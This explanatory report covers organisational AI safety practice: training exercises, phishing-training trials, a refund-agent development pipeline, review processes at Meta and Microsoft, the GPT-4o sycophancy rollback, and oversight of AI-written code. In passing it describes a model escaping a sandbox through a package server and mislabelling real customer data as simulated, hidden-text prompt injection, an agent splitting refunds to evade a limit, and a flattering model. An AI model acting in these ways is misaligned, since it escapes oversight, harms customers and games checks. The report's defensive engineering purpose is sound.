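Anthropic's 2026 incidents make a good example because people in different roles could have caught the open connection, the misunderstanding with the partner, and the prompts that set no scope. The roles and exercises below are hypothetical.

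| Role | Skill | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who sets up the sandbox | Testing isolation from the inside instead of trusting the documents | The documents promise "no internet access". Direct connections fail, but the server that supplies software packages also passes on other requests. The engineer has 45 minutes to find the route, close it and write an automatic check for it |
| Product manager who orders the tests | Giving each check to a named person and holding the start until it is done | Launch is nine days away. In the draft agreement, each side assumes that the other will test the connection. While the manager is reading it, the contractor calls and offers to start tonight |
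| Evaluator who writes the prompts and monitors the runs | Setting the scope, and noticing when a model has left the exercise | The evaluator first rewrites a prompt that gives no limits, then has ten minutes for each of four transcripts. In one, the model finds real customers' details on a website and describes the site as part of the simulation. Two are harmless, and one is unclear |

The harmless transcripts matter because a set containing only disasters would teach evaluators to stop every run. An evaluator who stops all four catches the escape but also ends two good runs, and colleagues soon learn to ignore evaluators who do that. The three participants should then spend half an hour together. The engineer may have wondered why nobody had tested the connection before, which the product manager's agreement explains.

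The right training format depends on the skill. An engineer can practise alone on a broken sandbox, which is easy to copy. Judging an unclear transcript needs discussion. The educators Madaio and colleagues interviewed preferred small live groups for subjects like that, even though self-study reaches more people.

Some engineers will first need a reason to care. Nahar and colleagues tried to give them one with a system that uses language models to write short stories about unexpected harm from products like the reader's own. In one story, a maintenance system keeps postponing repairs to an accessibility lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift traps the disabled employee who depends on it. The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no prior interest in responsible AI. Readers of these stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as people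 who read more ordinary stories, and they found five times as many new categories of harm.

The effect is large, but it concerns attention during a study session, and the same people might go back to skipping the template a month later. Engineers can also dismiss an invented story as far-fetched. Real incidents avoid this problem, and those from 2026 are surprising enough to use instead.

Training should work best just before people need it. The company could require the exercise before giving engineers permission to launch tests, so that new engineers do it in the week of their first launch instead of when a yearly reminder arrives. This also keeps the list of trainees up to date when people change jobs. Managers still have to schedule two hours for it, or people will rush through it so they can launch.

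How often to repeat the training is partly guesswork. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which people's scores on security quizzes fell to their starting level after four or five months. That suggests repeating exercises on rare tasks every quarter, with a new fault each time. An engineer who sets up sandboxes every week already gets plenty of practice and may need a new exercise only when the tools change or another incident happens.

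### What Microsoft and Google offer

In 2026, Microsoft introduced role-based learning paths in responsible AI, with different courses for engineers, lawyers, sales staff and others. Its company-wide business conduct course, which 99% of employees have completed, also covers the subject. Between January and the publication of its 2026 report, Microsoft's programme for machine learning and data science held more than 45 sessions on responsible AI, with over 4,000 attendees, or about 90 per session.

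The threat-modelling workshops for more than 3,000 engineers look more promising. Threat modelling is now part of the engineers' normal development process, so they have a chance to use what they learned. An engineer who learns to list the ways an agent could misuse a payment tool can do the same for the next product.

All these figures measure attendance. More useful measures would be how many designs the engineers changed after a workshop, or whether their lists contained the attacks that testers found later. Microsoft already reviews generative AI products before release, so it could compare the problems reviewers find in products from teams that attended with those in products from teams that didn't. Keen teams probably signed up first, which could skew the comparison.

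In Google's moral imagination workshops, a whole engineering or product team discusses the ethical choices in its own project, which is close to the kind of learning that Solyst and colleagues describe. Feedback forms would be a poor way to evaluate such a workshop, since most people enjoy a good discussion. It would be better to follow the teams for some months and compare how many tests they add and features they drop with the numbers for teams still waiting for a workshop.

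### What the law requires

Companies that operate in the European Union also have a legal reason to train people. Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, originally required companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff and others who operate the systems for them had sufficient AI literacy. AI literacy means roughly the knowledge and skills to use AI sensibly and recognise the harm it can do. Since July 2026, Article 4 has required companies only to take measures that support AI literacy.

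Suppose a company shows 200 employees a one-hour video, and 30 of them still can't tell when the customer-service chatbot should hand a conversation to a human. The original wording rewarded results, at least on paper, so the company had a reason to test employees and teach some of them again. Under the current wording, showing the video counts as a measure that supports literacy, regardless of what those 30 learned.

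The practical difference may be small. The original version never set a pass mark, so a company worried about compliance could respond to the vague duty with a generic course and an attendance list, or with a quiz so easy that everyone reached a "sufficient" level. A company that no longer has to show a level for every employee might even spend the money on harder exercises for fewer people, though it has no legal incentive to do so.

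A company could satisfy either version without teaching its engineers any of the skills in the table above, because literacy is different from engineering skill. An engineer can know that AI models invent facts and sometimes cheat, and still be unable to isolate a sandbox.

### Whether compulsory training changes conduct

The largest experiments on this question concern phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to get a password or install harmful software. Many companies require a yearly security course. Many also send staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks, a method called embedded training. Phishing suits research because researchers can count what people do instead of asking them.

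Ho and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, during eight monthly simulated phishing campaigns in 2023. Employees who had taken the compulsory yearly security course within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. If the course taught people something that they gradually forgot, recent trainees should have done better. The hospital had no group that never took the course, so the study could not rule out a small lasting benefit for everyone.

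To test embedded training, the study randomly assigned hospital employees to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group that saw an error page with no advice. Training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%, or 1.7 percentage points on average. The choice of message made far more difference. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

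One reason for the small effect is that people hardly looked at the pages. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who had finished an interactive lesson, with questions to answer, had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one and didn't finish. They may just have been more careful. Ho and colleagues point out that employees who finished a plain page of advice showed no such advantage, which suggests that the interactive lesson itself helped. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because answering every question takes more effort than scrolling to the bottom of a page, so the employees who did it were probably more conscientious.

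The study covers one organisation and counts only clicks, not whether people entered a password. But an earlier trial in a different industry was even less favourable to training. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports on a company in logistics, finance, transport and IT services that sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of those who fell for an email, chosen at random, saw a training page. The trained half clicked more often than the other half (3,593 times against 3,087) and also took dangerous actions, such as submitting a password, more often (2,730 times against 2,155).

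A false sense of security might explain this. In a questionnaire after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the training page agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 people completed the questionnaire, and not all of them remembered the page.

Employees could close the page, so this trial tested voluntary training. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports a second trial that came closer to testing mandatory training, with 4,554 employees and three fake phishing emails over six weeks. Enforced training brought no significant improvement among the people most likely to fall for phishing. Training did help the wider group, but a simple warning about the consequences of failing worked at least as well, so the benefit seems to have come from the reminder rather than the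 lesson. Rewards for reporting suspicious emails made no observable difference.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) repeated the test on 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm and again found that the training did not work.

The design of the training page may still matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 19,341 university employees over 17 campaigns. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Hydari and colleagues estimate that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people, but that clicking and then seeing the training page also raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that urged people to report suspicious emails could largely remove this increase. The data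 are observational and so weaker evidence than the trials, but they favour training that gives people a specific action to take.

Together, the trials suggest that a yearly course or a page of advice is unlikely to change general staff's behavior much. The hospital's employees still clicked on phishing links after completing a compulsory course about phishing.

### Engineers practising their own trade

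Engineers might benefit more from training in their own work than employees do from phishing training. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun left open whether their findings apply to software engineering companies. Phishing emails arrive while people are busy with something else, and the 2024 trial suggests that people fall for them more through inattention than ignorance. An engineer who sets up a sandbox is already working on the subject of the training and can spend an hour on it. Unlike a nurse who has been taught about suspicious links, the engineer can also turn the lesson into an automatic check that protects colleagues who never took the course.

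Skill with computers offers only partial protection, though. In the 15-month trial, office staff who used computers all day were no better at resisting the fake emails than field staff who rarely used them, but they reported 22% of the emails, compared with about 10% for the field staff. The data scientists in Nahar and colleagues' study were also working in their own field, yet they ignored much of what the governance team had prepared for them.

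Some safety decisions also resemble decisions about phishing. An alert reaches an engineer who is busy with other work, it is probably a false alarm, and ignoring it is the quickest way to get back to that work. More knowledge might have helped OpenAI's on-call staff who saw no need to stop the evaluation in June 2026. But the phishing results suggest relying more on reminders and on rules like OpenAI's new one, which makes pausing the default for the most severe alerts.

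The 15-month trial also tested warnings in the email program. A third of the employees saw a short warning above each fake email, a third saw a longer one that listed reasons for suspicion, and a third saw none. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times, the group with short warnings 1,427 times and the group with long ones 1,289 times. The difference between the two kinds of warning was not significant. Because only the fake emails carried warnings, some employees may have learned that a warning meant an exercise. Even so, the warnings cut clicks by about two-thirds, far more than the training pages did. For an engineer who sets up tests, the equivalent would be a launch script that tries to reach the internet from inside the sandbox and does not start the test if it connects.

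## Placing safety checks in product development

Product teams can put checks like that launch script at every stage of development, though many such checks are easier to weaken than a script.

Suppose an online furniture shop wants an AI agent to handle customer service. The agent will read messages, photos and order records, and issue refunds on its own. The shop has 20,000 customer conversations a week. Eight engineers and a product manager will build the agent using another company's model.

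| Step | What goes in | Who acts | What comes out | How it turns into form-filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk screening | The proposal and answers to a few factual questions | Product manager; a central reviewer checks a sample | A risk level and a list of required steps | Teams learn which answers lead to the easy route |
| Threat modelling | A diagram of the agent's data, tools and permissions | Engineers, a champion or specialist, and someone who handles refunds | A ranked list of threats, with a defence for each | The team copies the last product's list |
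| Written safety requirements | The list of threats | Engineers draft them; the risk owner approves them | Statements that a test could prove false | The wording is so vague that nothing could breach it |
| Evaluations on every change | The requirements, and each change to the code, prompt or model | Engineers write the tests; a server runs them | A pass, or a fail that blocks the change | The team loosens or deletes tests that fail |
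| Launch gate | Test results, testers' notes and unsolved problems | Someone with the authority to refuse | A launch, a limited launch or a refusal | Managers announce the date first, and every exception gets through |
| Monitoring | Records of what the live agent does | The engineer on call | Alerts, and a pause if necessary | Nobody looks at the dashboard |
| Incident review | An accident or near miss | The people involved, led by someone from another team | Changes to the earlier steps | Every review concludes that people should be more careful |

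### Risk screening

Screening determines how much attention a product gets, so the questions need answers that someone can check. A product manager asked whether a refund agent is "high-risk" will probably answer optimistically. That is harder to do when the question is whether the agent can move money without a person approving each payment, because a reviewer can check the answer against the permissions the agent requests.

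Microsoft screens its products in this way. Employees answer a few fact-based questions, and software then routes them to the requirements that apply, with quality checks on the result. The requirements come from the company's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, which more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rebuild in the past year. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the new structure has core requirements that always apply, with separate sets for models, platforms and applications. It also has scenario requirements that apply only in certain cases, such as agents or emotionally sensitive conversations, and that Microsoft can update as risks change. The refund agent would have to meet the core requirements for applications and the scenario requirements for agents.

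Microsoft also requires a "Sensitive Use" review for some products. A product qualifies if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, risk significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. A refund agent doesn't obviously meet any of these criteria, but Microsoft would probably review it too. The company reviewed Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, because of what it could do without a person. From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases, over 30% of them related to agents.

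Microsoft also describes the nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews from the same year as cases that employees submitted for expert guidance, which could be less thorough than full reviews. Microsoft doesn't say how many launches the reviews delayed or stopped. The count is good evidence that review has become routine at Microsoft, but not that it is strict.

If each review takes 10 hours, 2,500 reviews take 25,000 hours. At 1,700 working hours a year, that is about 15 full-time reviewers, which a company of Microsoft's size can easily afford. The 10 hours is an assumption. At 40 hours per review the company would need about 59 reviewers, and at two hours it would need three, though two hours is enough time to do little more than read the forms.

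### Meta's automated reviews

Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, according to *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* by Protti (2026), the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for product. By the same calculation, if Meta conducts 30,000 reviews a year and each takes 10 hours, it needs about 176 reviewers. If software handles 90% of the reviews, Meta needs about 18 reviewers.

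*Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, May 2025) reported on internal Meta documents describing a plan to soon automate up to 90% of risk assessments. Previously, product teams could not release an update to billions of users until risk assessors had approved it. Under the new process, a team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" listing the risks and requirements. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but this would no longer be the default, and the product team would decide whether to request it.

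Meta's stated reason was to simplify decisions. It said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that experts would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated ones. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, agreed that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI in its reviews, with people checking it.

Other former staff objected. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't evaluate them mainly on privacy. Meta evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. A former executive expected faster launches with less scrutiny to create more risk.

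Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, replied in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that AI was not making risk decisions. He said people would write rules in advance, for example on deleting data, software would apply them, and anything the rules didn't cover would go to a person. Sherman also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decisions, and said the process would first cover privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security.

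Both sides could be right about the rules they have in mind. Software can apply a fixed rule on deleting data more reliably than a tired reviewer. Recognising a project that the rules don't fit is harder. If the furniture shop's product manager describes the refund agent as "a chatbot with access to orders", an automatic decision might include ten sensible rules about personal data and none about money. A reviewer who talked to the team for half an hour would probably ask about the money. Leaving the product team to request that conversation is the weakest part of the plan, because the team has a launch date and may not know what it has missed.

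Months later, in October 2025, Meta eliminated an undisclosed number of roles in its risk organisation (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Protti told staff that automation had made compliance more accurate and reliable, so the company needed fewer people in some areas.

By March 2026, AI did a first pass in most cases and experts checked its work. The AI also filled in documents before a review and looked for problems while engineers were still writing code. Protti describes the aim as a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default". Earlier warnings help because a flaw is easier to fix before anyone has built on it. Protti reports better results but gives no figures. Meta could produce figures by having experts review a random sample of projects without seeing the automatic decision, and counting how often they would have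 required more than it did.

Meta explored cutting some teams by up to 60% in its broader attempt to replace staff with AI, then cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents underdelivered, according to Stan (2026) in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*.

### From threats to tests

The refund agent can move money, so it goes from screening to threat modelling. The engineers spend two hours with a safety champion and a clerk who has handled refunds for years. The clerk is probably the most useful participant because they have already seen most of the tricks that customers try.

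The team can also check for the risks covered by Microsoft's method for agents, which is part of its Security Development Lifecycle for building secure software. The method covers misuse of tools, agents that gain permissions they shouldn't have, false information planted in an agent's memory, and agents that interfere with one another.

The team turns each threat into a requirement and each requirement into a test.

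| Threat | Requirement | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A customer claims that a manager has already approved a $900 refund | The payment service rejects refunds above $100 unless a member of staff approves them | Send the payment service requests for $100.01 and $900 |
| A photo of a broken chair contains hidden text that orders a full refund | The agent never follows instructions in customers' files | Give the agent 40 such files, many times each |
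| A customer enters someone else's order number | The agent can open only the logged-in customer's orders | Request 50 orders that belong to other people |
| The agent splits a $300 refund into three parts to get round the limit | The $100 limit applies to all refunds on an order within 30 days | Give the agent a fair claim for $300 and count the refunds |

A requirement such as "the agent must handle refunds responsibly" is quick to write, but no test could show that the agent had broken it.

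Copilot Cowork has a similar approval rule. It needs the user's explicit approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. This works because the user is an employee acting within their existing permissions. In the furniture shop, the user is the customer who wants the money, so the shop's staff have to give approval. If the shop's product team copied Microsoft's rule unchanged, customers could approve their own requests for money.

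Most of the requirements in the table depend on ordinary code outside the model. One test can show whether the payment service rejects a refund of $100.01. The rule about hidden text needs repeated tests because it depends on the model, which might ignore such text 99 times and follow it once.

Rare failures make testing more expensive. If the agent obeys a certain file 1% of the time, 20 runs have an 82% chance of showing no failure (0.99²⁰). With 300 runs, the chance is about 5%. Testing all 40 files 300 times takes 12,000 conversations. At two cents each, that costs $240, or $4,800 a day if the team makes 20 changes. It would be more sensible to run each file 10 times on every change, for $8, and do the full test every night and before each release. A small change in the model's behaviour might then go unnoticed until the next morning, which is acceptable as long as nothing goes live before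 the full test.

Microsoft has released ASSERT, which helps teams turn written rules for an agent into repeatable tests. Its RAMPART tool does the same with the findings of red teams, the people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, so that teams notice if an update brings back an old flaw.

Running the tests on every change makes them hard to skip, but a team under pressure could still adjust the agent's prompt until it passes on all 40 files, even though it would still fail on a new file with slightly different wording. Someone outside the team should therefore keep a second set of files that the engineers never see, and replace those files now and then.

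### The launch gate and the flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update went through OpenAI's launch process. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

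Before launch, the new version looked good in OpenAI's usual evaluations and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried it with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised flattery. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model.

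OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for OpenAI to have deployed a model with goals so clearly different from the ones it wanted. OpenAI was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance. But its launch process included no evaluation for flattery, so breaking the written rule could not block the launch. The evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, while tests for deception and invented facts served more to track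 progress.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It added an evaluation for flattery and agreed to treat problems with deception, reliability, personality and other behaviour as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good. Volunteers would test some updates in an extra "alpha" phase, and the company would announce even subtle changes.

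The commitment on testers' judgement would have made the most difference in April, and is also the hardest to keep. Testers nearly always dislike something, and a company that stopped for every complaint would never launch. The unease about GPT-4o looks more significant now than it could have before the release. A team can make the decision easier by agreeing beforehand how it will respond to complaints. For example, five testers could each spend a day with the refund agent and write their notes separately. If two of them raised the same worry, the team would delay the launch by three days while an engineer wrote a test for it. Because everyone would have agreed to the delay in advance, nobody would have to argue for it on launch day.

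The refund agent could easily fail in the same way as GPT-4o, because customers like getting money back. Suppose that in a trial of 1,000 conversations, the share of satisfied customers rises from 78% to 91%, and the product manager wants to launch. But the agent also gave refunds in 11% of the conversations, compared with 6% when staff handled them. The agent may be fairer than the staff were, or it may give in to anyone who complains. The clerk can find out by reading 50 of the conversations that ended in a refund, and the shop shouldn't launch before then.

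A gate can also allow a limited launch. Microsoft released Copilot Cowork to an early-access programme in late March 2026 and to everyone else in June. The team behind its Ask Microsoft web agent, which answers customers' questions about products, stops deployment if evaluation results fall below a set standard.

If the furniture shop gives the agent 5% of its conversations, the agent handles 1,000 a week. A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in the first week, and an 86% chance within two weeks. At full volume, it would occur about 20 times a week. A limited launch keeps the damage small while people look for the fault, though they may still miss it.

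The person who decides all this needs the authority to refuse. Where that person should sit in the company is a separate problem.

### Monitoring and incident review

Before launch, the team sets the thresholds that will trigger a pause. The shop normally refunds at most $1,500 in its busiest hour, so the agent's ability to issue refunds switches off automatically if they reach $4,000 in an hour. The engineer on call can also switch it off by hand while the agent continues answering questions. This makes it much easier to act on a doubtful alert, because the engineer doesn't have to shut down customer service.

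Someone also has to check that the records are complete. External researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the main audit log. Microsoft could investigate whether this had happened only because another logging system had recorded the activity. It searched more than 90 million log entries, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw or harmed customers, and repaired the main log. The furniture shop can test its records by making a few refunds and comparing the log with the bank statement.

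Now suppose the payment service is slow one Saturday. The agent gets no confirmation for some refunds and sends them again. Over six hours, 140 customers each receive a second payment, averaging $45. The loss is $6,300, but total refunds never reach $4,000 in any hour, so the automatic pause doesn't start. A customer reports the extra payment on Monday.

The review should go back through the earlier steps. Concluding that the on-call engineer should have watched more closely would be useless. The $100 limit didn't stop the two $45 refunds because they came to only $90. The evaluations used a simulated payment service that always replied immediately. Nobody thought of slow payments during threat modelling because the engineer who runs the payment service wasn't there.

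The team gives every claim a reference number so that the payment service will pay it only once. It adds delays to the simulated service and invites the payment engineer to the next threat-modelling session. Each change has a named owner, and the next version can't launch until all the changes are done.

Larger companies have to sort through many more reports. Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases, 28% of which turned out not to be vulnerabilities. Microsoft used what it learned from the cases to adjust its safeguards. It has also written response plans for 13 types of incident and rehearses them.

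Publishing a review can help other companies too. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update reminded the programmer Willison (2025) of a good outage postmortem, the analysis that software teams write after a service fails. Engineers already know how to write these, so incident review may be the easiest of the seven steps to introduce.

### When AI agents write the code

All these steps become harder when the product changes faster than people can read the changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, each engineer completed. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. The average developer's monthly total rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to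 44.3 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of pull requests.

Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

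People approved about half of all changes without comment throughout. The company kept up mainly by moving review to software.

This may not have done much harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. But He and colleagues treat these results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because such measures miss defects that nobody has found yet. This is especially serious for safety. If a change removed the refund limit, everything would seem to work until a customer noticed. The company had many new code repositories and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may see smaller gains in output.

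Public code shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the open-source projects of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that had no trace of AI. The review rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though this gap disappears when weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

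*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes people made with AI in open-source projects received no explicit review before they were closed. Contributors who didn't own the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members, although one would expect more care with people who know the code less well.

For the refund team, the same growth would raise the number of changes from about 168 a month to 352. At half an hour each, careful review would take 176 hours a month instead of 84, or 22 hours per engineer. Some engineers would start approving changes without reading them. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. The refund team might require a person to review any change that affects refund limits, permissions, logs or the evaluations themselves. If that covers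 30 changes a month, an engineer can spend an hour on each, and review will take 30 hours a month instead of 176.

#### Safety rules as instructions

Developers also write rules for coding agents in instruction files that the agents read before they start work. The refund team could add a line such as "never raise the refund limit". In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared the instructions in real projects with the code that agents produced. The agents complied more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those they followed consistently and those they never followed. The refund team would therefore need to check whether agents follow its rule.

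Instruction files don't often cover safety. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites an earlier study of 2,303 such files that found security content in only 14.8% of them. The paper also examines whether Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a permission, sandbox setting or other built-in control that can enforce a written rule. When such a control exists, it is a better choice than a written instruction for preventing anything that must never happen. The refund team, for example, should keep the limit in a file that the coding agent has no permission to change. Written instructions are still useful for requests that are hard to enforce, such as keeping changes small enough for a person to read.

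#### Automated and human reviewers

An automated reviewer reads every change without tiring, but it misses many defects. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers on real defects, the strongest reviewer found only about a third of them. At that rate, if the refund team's code gains 30 defects in a month, the reviewer would miss about 20. It is well worth having as an extra reader, but it can't replace the engineer who checks the refund limit.

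*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that AI-written security fixes tended to repeat a few known weaknesses, including injection, where an attacker gets a program to treat input as a command. Human reviewers often missed these flaws and rejected other changes over minor issues. A short list of recurring flaws, open beside the code, would probably help reviewers more than another general course on secure programming.

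After a series of outages, Amazon began to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*. One outage stopped customers from buying anything for nearly six hours. An internal briefing listed new uses of generative AI without established safeguards as one contributing factor. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* (2026) adds that only some of the incidents involved AI tools, and that the rule gives more work to a workforce that Amazon has cut by more than 30,000 since October 2025. Amazon denies that the cuts caused more disruptions.

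Amazon's rule puts experienced people where mistakes can do serious damage. But if a senior engineer supports six colleagues who each make 44 changes a month, nearly all with AI, that engineer has 264 changes to approve. At half an hour each, this takes 132 hours, most of a working month. Amazon would do better to limit the rule to changes that could take down a service.

What a company rewards also affects how carefully people review changes. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI the engineers use. That should reduce the temptation to produce changes for their own sake, although an engineer who spends a day preventing an outage may still have no result to show.

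However good coding agents become, engineers will still have to decide whether $100 is the right refund limit, which errors the shop can tolerate, and when a test result is too good to believe. A coding agent could write 300 tests for the refund agent in a morning, all of which assume that the payment service replies immediately. An engineer can remove the refund limit from a copy of the system and run the tests again, and if they all still pass, none of them was testing the limit.

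## Where safety staff sit and who answers for the outcome

Whether someone can refuse a launch depends partly on who manages them. A reviewer who reports to the head of the product may lose a pay rise for saying no. A reviewer outside the product team can refuse more freely, but may hear about the product too late to improve it. Companies place safety staff in four main ways, each with some loss of independence or knowledge of the product.

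### Four arrangements

A central safety team has no stake in any one launch date. Its members can hold a refund agent and a medical chatbot to the same standard, and they remember how last year's products failed. After an accident, everyone knows whom to ask. When such a team fails, it is usually because it reviews products too late. By the time the reviewers see the refund agent, engineers have built it around direct access to the payment service, and the reviewers can only approve it or delay it by a month. They approve it with conditions that nobody follows up. A company can catch this problem early by checking how long before launch the reviewers first see each product and how many of last quarter's conditions are still open.

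If an engineer suggests giving a product access to payments, an embedded specialist hears about it that day, when changing the plan takes an afternoon. But the head of product sets the specialist's pay and is usually short of engineers, so the specialist starts helping with ordinary bugs in busy weeks and is soon doing so most weeks. It is also unpleasant to keep objecting to close colleagues. The first warning sign is that safety work shrinks from four days a week to one on the specialist's calendar. Another is that the specialist hasn't objected to anything in writing for six months, unless the product poses little risk.

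Champions take up little staff time. In a company of 400 engineers, 20 champions who each spend half a day a week on safety use as much working time as two full-time staff, and every team has someone nearby who knows its code. The main weakness is that each champion's half-day is controlled by a manager with a deadline, who may want it for other work. Colleagues may also treat a chat with the champion as approval, which the champion has no power to give. Warning signs are that fewer champions attend their monthly meeting, nobody replaces those who leave, and their performance reviews don't mention the role.

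A company can also embed specialists but give them a manager outside the product team, who sets their pay, hears their disagreements and can stop a launch. The specialists then learn about problems early and can object without risking their pay. This costs more, and the two managers will sometimes want opposite things. It fails when the outside manager has the role in name only, for example when the product lead writes the specialist's review "because they work together every day", or when an objection takes three weeks to reach someone who can act on it in a team that releases every fortnight.

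Embedding safety staff in product teams, with separate oversight, looks best for products that could do serious harm, and safety champions look best for the rest. This judgement is based on case histories and interviews. A company would have to try different arrangements in similar teams to test it properly.

### Responsibility without authority

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed people whom Silicon Valley companies had put in charge of ethics without giving them the power to do the job. They called these people "ethics owners". In company language, the owner of a project often coordinates it across departments without being solely responsible for it, so an ethics owner has to get results from engineers who report to somebody else. The researchers found that ethics owners worked within beliefs their companies already held: that talented people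 can be trusted to sort things out, that technology can solve most problems, and that the market decides what is possible. Within those beliefs, it is much harder for an ethics owner to persuade the company not to sell something than to get a testing tool adopted.

*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), by Bogdana Rakova, Jingying Yang and colleagues, draws on interviews with people who worked on responsible AI in industry. Companies commonly acted only after outside pressure, such as bad press, and individuals did much of the work on top of their official jobs.

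*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, is the most useful of these studies on where staff should sit. Ali and colleagues found three barriers to ethics work. Product launches took priority over ethics. Companies rewarded what they could measure, and ethics is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. Staff without formal power depend on favours and trust, which they have to rebuild with strangers after a reorganisation. They also concluded that people who raised problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

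All three studies rely mainly on the accounts of people doing the work. A head of product might remember the same arguments differently, and some of the objections may have been bad. Most of the interviewees worked on ethics in the broad sense, but the mismatch between duty and power doesn't depend on the subject, so a specialist in sandbox security would probably face it too.

Engineers have power over their own code, but if they all share the duty, an alert is least likely to be read when it matters most. Suppose alerts from the refund agent go to a channel that eight engineers share, and each has a 30% chance of looking at any given alert. If they acted independently, somebody would look 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸), which is better than many single people manage. But on launch day all eight are busy with the same launch, and each can see that seven others have received the alert, so they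 all become less likely to look at the same time.

An engineer who opens the alert may still not act on it, thinking that pausing refunds is the product manager's decision, while the product manager thinks an engineer would have reported any problem. Afterwards, everyone can truthfully say they did their part. Something similar happened in 2026, when a misunderstanding left both Anthropic and its testing partner unaware of the open internet connection.

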